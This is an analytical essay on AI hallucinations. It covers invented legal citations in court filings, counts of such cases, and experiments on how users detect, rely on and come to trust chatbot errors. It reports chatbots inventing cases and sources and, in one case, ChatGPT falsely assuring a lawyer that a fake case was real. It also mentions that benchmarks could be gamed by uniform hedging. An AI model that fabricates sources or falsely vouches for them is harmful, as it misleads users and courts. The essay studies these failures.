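The best-known invented source is a court case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A lawyer for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT for legal research and cited *Varghese* and other non-existent decisions in a brief. ChatGPT had told him that *Varghese* was real when he asked. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. In June 2023 Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

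The judge attached a copy of *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then imported its full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Checking an answer against a trusted database protects users only if the database contains no fake cases.

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 for a review of a system that penalises welfare recipients, and published the review in 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations still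 stood, but invented references make it harder for anyone else to judge what those recommendations are based on.

Air Canada's customer could have caught the error by reading one page. A reader who looks up an invented case won't find it, but a typing error or a gap in the database could also make the search fail. Rudge knew the field well enough to doubt the titles.

### Counting court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, has kept a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin includes a case if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations.

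The failures and their consequences vary widely across the entries. A lawyer in Colorado had to pay $28,000, most of it in costs. A German court reduced an expert's fee to nothing, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order because a judge had used false quotations. In Indiana, a man representing himself got permission to file an index verifying his citations, but the index contained more hallucinations. A Kentucky lawyer said he had found his cases himself and then entered them into ChatGPT to bring out the favourable arguments, but his filing contained three invented cases and misrepresented two others.

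Not all of these errors are inventions. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Citation of a case that does not exist | 53% |
| Misrepresentation of a real case | 26% |
| False quotation | 20% |

The true share of misrepresentations is probably higher than the recorded share. A clerk can identify a non-existent case with one search, but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument.

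Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. No count of cases can settle whether he is right, because the number recorded is a product of several unknown quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share of those that reach the database

The last factor is itself a product, since somebody has to catch the error, the court has to write about it and the collector has to find the decision. If people made 100,000 AI-assisted filings in a quarter, 2% had an error and a fifth of those reached the database, it would gain 400 cases. It would also gain 400 if 1% had an error and two fifths reached it. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has the real ones.)

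The number of cases varies by source. According to a UNC Law Library comparison, in early June 2026 Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning to 889 and Westlaw had attached its own to 797. A British tracker described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 that October, but it includes suspected cases.

The recent trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits better models and tools, which is plausible because searching the web removes many invented references. But the numbers would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully or judges stopped commenting on every false citation, and the counts for recent quarters may rise as more decisions are found. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*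 (Keckley, 2026) reports a warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. If models invent fewer cases but misdescribe as many real ones as before, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

The number of Canadian decisions involving case law invented by AI is still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves account for 83% of the decisions examined, and they are less likely than lawyers to subscribe to a legal database. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed hallucinated material had most often used chatbots. This doesn't prove that specialised tools are safer, because far more people use chatbots.

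Courts probably catch an unusually large share of the language-model errors in legal filings, because each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's filings and the judge has to read both. A news summary on a phone doesn't get this scrutiny, so whether anyone catches an error there depends on the reader.

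## Experiments on whether people notice and adopt the errors

People who ask a chatbot about a fare or a symptom usually want an answer and aren't looking for mistakes. To find out what they do with a wrong answer, researchers deliberately give them one.

Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, review research on the chatbots that organisations offer for tasks such as health advice and product searches. They separate three responses that this research often runs together:

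- *Scepticism*: the user recognises that an answer is wrong or may need checking.
- *Verification*: the user consults one or more sources to check it.
- *Reliance*: the user acts on the answer in making a decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 100 people the same wrong answer. Seventy suspect nothing and use it. The other 30 have doubts, and 15 of them check. Of those who check, 12 find the error, while 3 consult a bad source, are reassured, and use the answer. Of the 15 who don't check, 7 use it anyway. In total, 80 people rely on the wrong answer (70 + 3 + 7).

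The total would also be 80 if all 100 had been suspicious and 80 had been in too much of a hurry to care. If an experiment records only people's final decisions, researchers can't tell these cases apart. The difference matters because a warning might help people who suspect nothing but would not help those who are already suspicious.

### Scepticism

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people questions with answers that were genuine or contained a minor or major hallucination. Some participants also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. They all rated how accurate each answer seemed, and could like, dislike or share it.

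On average, participants rated the genuine answers as most accurate and the major hallucinations as least accurate, with the minor ones in between. Their likes and shares followed the same pattern. The warning helped participants detect hallucinations without significantly lowering their belief in the genuine answers.

So people notice something even without a source to consult. But a lower average rating can mean that a few participants spotted the error, or that many felt slightly less sure without knowing why. Asking participants to judge accuracy also hints that some answers might be inaccurate. Outside an experiment, nobody asks people to do this, so they are probably less sceptical.

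The result for minor hallucinations is more worrying, because an error that looks minor in the text can have large consequences. For example, one extra character in a summary can change a drug dose from 5 milligrams to 50.

People who know a subject well may still miss such errors. Someone familiar with a novel may not know the particular fact that an answer gets wrong, and even a reader who can name a character's father when asked may not notice the wrong name in a fluent paragraph.

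An experiment could test whether readers miss errors because they don't know the facts or because they fail to use what they know. It would show them correct and false answers, then quiz them on the facts that the false answers got wrong. If some answers were fluent and others curt, it would also show whether style makes a difference.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin varied a chatbot's etiquette while people worked on a difficult quiz. They concluded that politeness made people less susceptible to the chatbot's errors.

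#### What evaluators looked at

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied in more detail how people judge an answer. Three evaluators assessed chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. The ten prompts in the first round were about real events, such as the Olympic Games, and the seven in the second were about everyday problems, such as passengers' rights when a bus is late. The six in the third were traps that asked about made-up things, such as a charter or summit that never existed.

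The evaluators tended to reward length and the number of references. One complained that an answer was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. Another marked an answer down for naming only one public health problem at the Olympics, although the question asked for just one. Answers with many references often scored well for credibility even when the links were broken or had little to do with the topic.

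The evaluators rarely objected to irrelevant material. When asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May, the French chatbot Le Chat recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then. One of the trap questions was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this.

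The evaluators also disagreed a lot. For example, one gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance because it contained no timetable. Another made much the same complaint but gave it the middle score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but their design can't establish this because the questions, the marking forms and the number of prompts all changed between rounds. The first round also left out the scoring of citations because of a mistake in preparing the materials, so the evaluators had little chance to show an interest in references until the second round, however difficult the tasks were.

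Three evaluators are also far too few to estimate how often people miss errors. They belonged to the research team, knew the purpose of the experiment and had academic backgrounds in communication. They are therefore a poor sample of the public, but their misses are more striking because they had more reason to be suspicious than most users.

### Reliance

People can doubt an answer and still use it, so researchers also need to compare what people decide with and without the model. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that made this comparison, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles for which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs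 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Some participants worked alone. Others could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it accurate on some questions and faulty on others. They were free to reject what it wrote, and they consulted it on more than half of the trials.

Compared with people working alone, participants in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave randomized when the assistant was wrong, so the 40-point gap is good evidence that its answers changed participants' answers. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after errors.

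Press reports usually give a different figure. According to ETV Bharat's *Less Accurate, More Confident* (2026), people accepted the assistant's incorrect answers 80% of the time. This presumably counts only the questions on which they consulted the assistant, since they could not accept answers they had not seen.

A 15-point drop in accuracy is compatible with an acceptance rate of 80%. Suppose someone who can solve half of the puzzles alone consults an assistant on half of them and accepts 80% of its answers, all of which are wrong. They would then give a wrong answer from the assistant on 40% of the puzzles (0.5 × 0.8). Half of those would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy falls by 20 points. It falls by less if they ask for help mainly with puzzles they couldn't have solved.

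The 80% may also include people the assistant did not influence. If it answered "10 cents", some of those who gave the same answer had probably thought of it themselves. The comparison with people working alone avoids this problem, because people working alone make the same intuitive mistakes.

#### When following the assistant pays

Following an assistant that is sometimes wrong can still be sensible. If the assistant is right on a share r of the questions, and the effects from the first experiment hold at every value of r, the average change in accuracy is

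25r − 15(1 − r) = 40r − 15

percentage points. This is positive if r is greater than 0.375. An assistant that got only half of the puzzles right would therefore raise average accuracy by 5 points, and one that got 90% right would raise it by 21. The assumption is rough, because people might follow a mostly wrong assistant less often. But it means that a high rate of accepting wrong answers does not by itself show that people would do better without the assistant. They would do better still if they could tell which answers to reject.

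In one experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants think harder by paying for correct answers and giving feedback after each question, so participants could learn that the assistant had misled them. This changed how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy, as it did under time pressure. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty assistant, as were those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering people's trust would make them more careful.

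Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They treat AI as a "System 3" alongside the intuitive System 1 and deliberate System 2 of older psychological theories. Wharton Executive Education (2026), which presents the research to managers, says System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two.

The experiments do not show that AI has a special place in human reasoning. A participant who worked through the puzzle, made a mistake and accepted the wrong answer would affect the accuracy figures in the same way as one who copied it without thinking. People also copy answers from colleagues who seem knowledgeable, so to test this the experiments would need another group that received the same answers from a person.

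#### Questions that models usually get wrong

A French-Italian study by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro had more dramatic results. ETV Bharat reports the study's figures for accuracy, confidence and the share of "I don't know" answers. If accuracy is measured over all questions, subtracting the shares of correct and "I don't know" answers from 100% gives the share of wrong answers.

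| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Correct | 27% | 9% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 29% | 88% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

If each wrong answer lost one point, people would score an average of −0.02 per question without AI and −0.79 with it. With AI, they no longer tended to abstain. Their average confidence (30%) was close to their accuracy (27%) without AI, but exceeded it by 67 percentage points with AI.

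The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* states the result in its headline as though it applied to AI advice in general. ProPakistani's *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident* has a similarly broad headline, but the article adds that the researchers built the tests around questions that models usually fail, including questions about visual details from films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

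Choosing such questions, like Shaw and Nave's hidden instructions, makes most of the advice wrong. The fall from 27% to 9% is therefore an estimate of what happens to people when AI misleads them. It does not measure how often AI misleads them, or whether they would be more accurate without it on the questions they normally ask. The same willingness to accept advice would have raised accuracy on questions that models usually get right.

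The fall in "I don't know" answers should be interpreted with the same care. Someone who doesn't remember a uniform and gets an answer from a usually reliable adviser has a reason to stop saying "I don't know". Participants erred by giving the advice too much weight on this kind of question, but they may have had no way of knowing that models are bad at it. Blanchard and colleagues list helping users to recognise riskier kinds of content as an open research problem.

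ETV Bharat reports that merely having AI available makes people less likely to recognise what they do not know. Comparing people who received advice with people who didn't can't show this, because the advice itself could explain the whole difference. A test would need a group who could consult a model but had not yet seen its answer.

The Next Web adds that monetary incentives barely helped. That is unsurprising for film details, because someone who has forgotten the colour of a uniform can't work it out by trying harder. Participants offered incentives in Shaw and Nave's study had less excuse, because they could check an answer to a puzzle by thinking about it.

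### Verification with the source at hand

Of these experiments, the ones that use puzzles come closest to testing readers who have the source. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Anyone who accepts "10 cents" has therefore missed a contradiction with a two-line text. However, the puzzles are designed to mislead intuition. Readers might do better with a summary if they read the article, because it takes no arithmetic to see that "exceeded expectations" contradicts "missed expectations".

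None of these experiments directly tested whether people notice and adopt errors that contradict or go beyond a source. Nahar and colleagues showed only questions and answers, without a source text. ETV Bharat's account of the French-Italian study describes AI advice but no text to check it against. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators saw references and sometimes looked for information elsewhere, but they had no document that the whole answer was supposed to follow. They gave good marks to answers with broken links, which shows that readers may count references without using them.

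Benchmark annotators provide better evidence about how people read with a source. FaithBench's annotators had each passage in front of them, but their first judgments sometimes agreed no better than chance. Some of the disagreement was about what should count as an error, but having the source does not make every error obvious.

These annotators also had instructions to look for errors, whereas a customer has to think of checking. Jake Moffatt relied on the Air Canada chatbot's answer even though the answer linked to the real policy. ETV Bharat's reporter did notice that a chatbot comparing two credit cards had given one of them the benefits of an unrelated card, but only because of earlier research into the cards. Neither case is much evidence of what most people do.

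An experiment would show participants one of three summaries of an article. One would be faithful, one would contradict the article, and one would add an unsupported claim. The article could be on the same screen, behind a link or unavailable. Researchers would record whether participants doubted the summary, whether they opened the article and which sentences they reported as wrong. Participants would then make a decision that depends on the facts. This would measure scepticism, verification and reliance separately in the same people. It would also show whether additions are harder to catch than contradictions, as one would expect.

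The faithful summaries are essential because a participant who reports every summary as wrong will catch every error. If readers flagged 60% of the bad summaries and 50% of the good ones, they would barely be telling them apart, although the 60% detection rate looks good on its own.

The share of bad summaries matters too. If half the summaries in an experiment are wrong, participants soon learn to be suspicious. A user whose tool makes an error in one summary out of 20 may check the first few against the source articles, find nothing wrong and stop checking. A realistic test would have to make errors as rare as they are in the product and run long enough for people to get used to the tool. That would be expensive, because most of the summaries participants read would contain no errors.

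## Experiments on what raises or lowers users' trust

People often miss a chatbot's errors, but sometimes they find out that an answer was wrong, for example when a link is dead, a colleague corrects them or the chatbot corrects itself. If they then stop using the chatbot altogether, they lose its correct answers, but if they carry on as before, the next error may mislead them too.

### After a visible error

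In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

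Chatbots don't seem to provoke this reaction reliably. Shaw and Nave's participants kept following a faulty assistant even when they got feedback after every puzzle. Perhaps someone stuck on a puzzle has less of an alternative than a forecaster, who can easily make their own guess.

Most evidence on how far trust falls comes from what people remember. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% that it had fallen slightly, and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some in the last group had never heard of hallucinations and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

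Several participants said their trust depended on the task. One said they would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about. People may therefore stop trusting a chatbot for some tasks but not others, but self-reports can't establish whether a wrong answer about a medicine makes anyone more careful with a recipe from the same chatbot. Researchers would have to show a wrong answer to one group but not another, then compare how both groups use the chatbot for the same task and for a different one.

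In the quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues, participants rated their trust in a chatbot on each of 30 questions and learned after each one whether they had answered correctly. Any fall in trust after a wrong answer should therefore appear in the next rating, but the paper reports only each group's average.

### Correction and apology

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested who should correct a chatbot's error. They had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from a web page, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

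All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. Participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected itself, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it, and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise differed by similar amounts.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged. Their experiment can't establish this, because the chatbot made an error in all three groups and the error was always corrected. Trust may have fallen in every group, but least in the one where the chatbot corrected itself.

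Higher trust after a self-correction isn't always deserved. One participant said that Drew's correction had reinforced their trust in the accuracy of its information. But the researchers had scripted the correction, and a real chatbot that corrects one error may leave several others uncorrected. Sen and Lee cite an earlier study in which people considered agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none, and a user who reasons this way would prefer the less accurate of two chatbots.

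In research on robots that failed repeatedly, apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust, but evidence that the system had improved raised trust above its initial level.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people which kind of apology they prefer from a chatbot. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making a mistake. They then chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the mistake and one that expressed empathy. They generally preferred the explanation, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a research paper. The study doesn't show whether any of these apologies restores trust, because the chatbot also fixed its mistake every time and the mistakes affected Alice rather than the participants.

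### Higher trust and better judgment

Until somebody finds an error, users have to judge an answer by the cues around it, such as citations, an explanation or a warning. A cue can raise or lower people's trust in all answers. It can also improve *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone accepts 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Cue A raises both rates by 20 points. Cue B raises acceptance of right answers by 10 points and lowers acceptance of wrong ones by 10. A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

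| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions per 100 answers, if 50 are wrong | Same, if 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 50% | 60 | 66 |
| Cue A | 90% | 70% | 60 | 78 |
| Cue B | 80% | 40% | 70 | 76 |

Cue A leaves the gap between the two rates at 20 points, so the user is no better at spotting errors. If half the answers are wrong, cue A doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. If only 20 are wrong, it leads to more correct decisions than cue B, because the user accepts more answers from a chatbot that is usually right. But the user also accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 10, compared with 8 under cue B. Someone checking drug doses might well prefer cue B even though it produces fewer correct decisions overall.

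An experiment can't distinguish the two cues if it shows people only wrong answers or only right ones, or if it reports only average trust.

### Citations

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on such cues. In 2024, a representative sample of 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw an answer labelled as AI-generated, others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results, and further groups saw the AI answer with an added cue, such as references. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answer was.

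On average, people trusted the text less when they believed AI had written it. References with links raised average trust, and invalid references, including invented and broken ones, raised it as much as valid ones, even though participants could click on the links. Those who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the page than those who saw the plain AI answer.

The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. References may matter less on subjects such as gun control, where many people have firm opinions, though the effect was also not significant for vaccine schedules.

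In this experiment, people failed to tell good references from bad ones. Li and Aral could not test whether references help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the text of each answer stayed the same, and a dead link doesn't make a true statement false. The failure is still worrying, because a made-up reference is easier to catch than a real one that doesn't support the claim, and Fan and colleagues often found the second kind in answers based on web search.

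Li and Aral also showed some participants the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful. Ratings were higher when this figure was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%. The figures were random, so they contained no information about the answer.

### Explanations

Many chatbots explain their answers, and some reasoning models also show users their intermediate steps (a *reasoning trace*). In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these explanations and traces help people judge an answer. They used hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.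 There were five groups of 25 people.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusions that only the arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Participants who saw a trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than those who saw no explanation, and accepted wrong answers almost exactly as often. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as the gap for arguments on both sides.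 Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by 4 points.

Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a 7-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the four explanations. It does suggest that showing both sides makes people more cautious than showing one, since they accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

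How helpful a trace seemed was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they thought the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but only 36% when they found it unhelpful. They judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Confusing traces came with wrong answers more often, so confusion was a useful warning sign.

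In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, explanations had a less favourable effect. They increased users' reliance on right and wrong answers alike, as cue A does, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Citations may therefore help users tell right answers from wrong ones when users can open them and see that they don't support the answer, even if the mere presence of citations only raises trust.

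### Tone and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people judged false information from an AI health assistant more credible when the assistant was more conversational. They told the 477 participants they were helping to test a new assistant, which then gave them the false information. McVerry (2026) gives one example, the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, in a university news report titled *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

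Liao and Sundar attribute this to the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. A conversational style apparently makes people less likely to see the assistant this way.

They also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest saw neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, according to McVerry.

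People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, which would explain part of the difference. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but few companies would put one in front of every answer. All the information was false, so any loss of trust was an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether the button would also have made people doubt a true answer. A good verification tool should raise trust in true answers, so a test of one should include them.

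### Politeness

Pak and colleagues had a chatbot answer 21 of 30 quiz questions correctly and give a plausible falsehood for the other nine. One group of students saw the answers in a neutral tone, and another saw versions with polite phrases such as "with respect".

Politeness may have reduced students' acceptance of wrong answers by more than the paper suggests when it calls the benefit modest. The paper reports that students selected the chatbot's wrong answer in 25% of trials with the neutral chatbot and 20% with the polite one. These seem to be shares of all 30 questions, not just the nine that the chatbot got wrong, because the students' quiz scores would otherwise be impossible. If so, students accepted about 7.5 of the nine wrong answers (83%) from the neutral chatbot and six (67%) from the polite one. They accepted right answers at nearly the same rate (91% and 89%). The gap between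 acceptance of right and wrong answers would then be 8 points for the neutral chatbot and 22 for the polite one.

The two groups' average trust ratings did not differ significantly, so Pak and colleagues would have missed the effect if they had used only a questionnaire.

The researchers suggest that polite wording made students pay more attention, since the polite group found the quiz more mentally demanding. The rewording may also have hinted at which answers were wrong. A second chatbot produced the polite versions, and the one published example of a polite falsehood, about the architect of Hearst Castle, ends by saying that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the correct answer has no such phrase. If the other polite falsehoods had similar phrases, the students may have been responding to those hints of doubt.

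Rejecting more wrong answers also did little to raise the students' scores, which were 69% with the polite chatbot and 68% with the neutral one. Copying every answer from the chatbot would have earned 70%. Students who doubted an answer still had to find the right one, and they had no source to consult.

### Disclaimers

Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 people read a conversation in which a chatbot explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. This disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the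 researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

More than half of the participants failed a question checking whether they remembered what they had read about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding these participants did not change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The chatbot's information was correct, and ignoring the disclaimer did no harm in this case.

The warning tested by Nahar and colleagues helped people detect hallucinations, but the participants were already rating answers for accuracy, and some of those answers were false. A general disclaimer is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can help people tell accurate answers from false ones only by prompting them to look more closely, and people who see it under every answer have little reason to do so.

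### Expressions of uncertainty

A statement of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure about this date", can vary from one answer to the next, unlike a disclaimer. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes an experiment by three students at Aalborg University in which 24 people asked a chatbot 20 yes/no questions. The chatbot answered either confidently or uncertainly, and referred to itself either as "I" or as "the system". Participants rated the confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source after reading them.

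Some participants reacted the other way. One lost trust immediately if the chatbot was too assertive, and another thought the chatbot was honest when it said it wasn't sure. The experiment had too few participants to show how common either reaction is. Participants could also see Google's top search result, and many trusted it more than the chatbot even when both gave the same answer.

Li and Aral tested highlighting that shows a model's confidence, with orange for low-confidence passages and green for high-confidence ones. It reduced trust in the answer as a whole, even when some passages were green, and reduced it more when only orange passages were marked. Highlighting is meant to help users decide which sentences to check, but participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell from the ratings whether anyone used it that way.

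The best evidence that expressing uncertainty can help people judge a model's answers comes from 2025 experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues. They measured the *calibration gap*, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, calculated from its probabilities. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

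### Matching the wording to the model's uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose making this kind of wording a goal of model development. They call it *faithful uncertainty*, which is unrelated to faithfulness to a source. A model has high *intrinsic* uncertainty if it would probably give conflicting answers when asked the same question again. Its *linguistic* uncertainty is the doubt its words express. The wording is faithful if the two match. For example, if a model is asked ten times when a television series began, and answers 1997 six times and other years the rest of the time, it should write that the year is probably 1997 but that it isn't sure.

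They argue for hedging because the alternative, abstaining, withholds many correct answers. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature, it would have to withhold about 28%. A model that hedges can give those answers and let the user decide what to do with them.

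Good calibration alone doesn't make hedges useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help anyone choose between answers. Suppose instead a model gives 100 answers, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%, and both figures are accurate. Then 45 of the confident answers are right and 5 are wrong, while 30 of the hedged answers are right and 20 are wrong. A user who accepts only the confident answers accepts 60% of the right ones (45 of 75) and 20% of the wrong ones (5 of 25), a gap of 40 percentage points.

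The user still can't tell the 30 right answers in the hedged half from the 20 wrong ones without checking. In an older experiment that Palod and colleagues cite, showing people confidence scores made their trust better calibrated but did not improve their decisions, because they couldn't separate right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

Yona and colleagues also propose counting only *confident* errors as hallucinations, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would not count. They reject uniform hedging because it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty about each answer. A benchmark using their definition would therefore have to measure that uncertainty, for example by asking every question several times. Otherwise, a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by adding "I think" to every answer.

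They respond to several objections, including that work on hedging would take effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that developers already have strong incentives to improve models' knowledge, and that the two goals complement each other. This seems right, since even a very knowledgeable model will sometimes be unsure.

It is harder to dismiss the commercial objection that, if users prefer decisive answers, a company that makes its chatbot hedge may lose them to a competitor. Yona and colleagues answer that their proposal doesn't apply to creative work, and that a chatbot can limit its hedging in a long answer to one date or one line of code. This would make hedging less annoying, but companies would still have an incentive to avoid it. The Aalborg participants found confident answers more credible, and in Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust even though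 it marked only parts of the text.

Another objection is that models may already represent which of their answers are true, and better methods of reading their internal states could then identify errors directly. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation exists for every obscure fact, but they think the search is worthwhile. They point out that faithful uncertainty only requires a model to report how sure it is, so a model can meet the requirement and still be confidently wrong. They call these cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

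Yona and colleagues limit their main argument to questions that a model answers from memory, and exclude contradictions of a source. Extending the argument to summaries would be difficult, because Agnimo and colleagues found that most measures of a model's uncertainty performed close to chance at detecting departures from a supplied text. If a model summarised the TechCorp article ten times and wrote "exceeded expectations" each time, wording that matched its measured uncertainty would still sound confident, and would give the reader no more reason to open the article.

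## Surveys and interviews on public confidence

A survey of a representative sample can estimate how many people use chatbots and how many say they trust them, which an experiment with a few hundred volunteers can't. But what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Surveys also tend to ask about accuracy in general, so someone who says chatbots are inaccurate may be thinking of an invented court case, an outdated answer or a bad summary.

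### Growth in use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, 49% answered yes to "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" When Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question in late June, 51% said yes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

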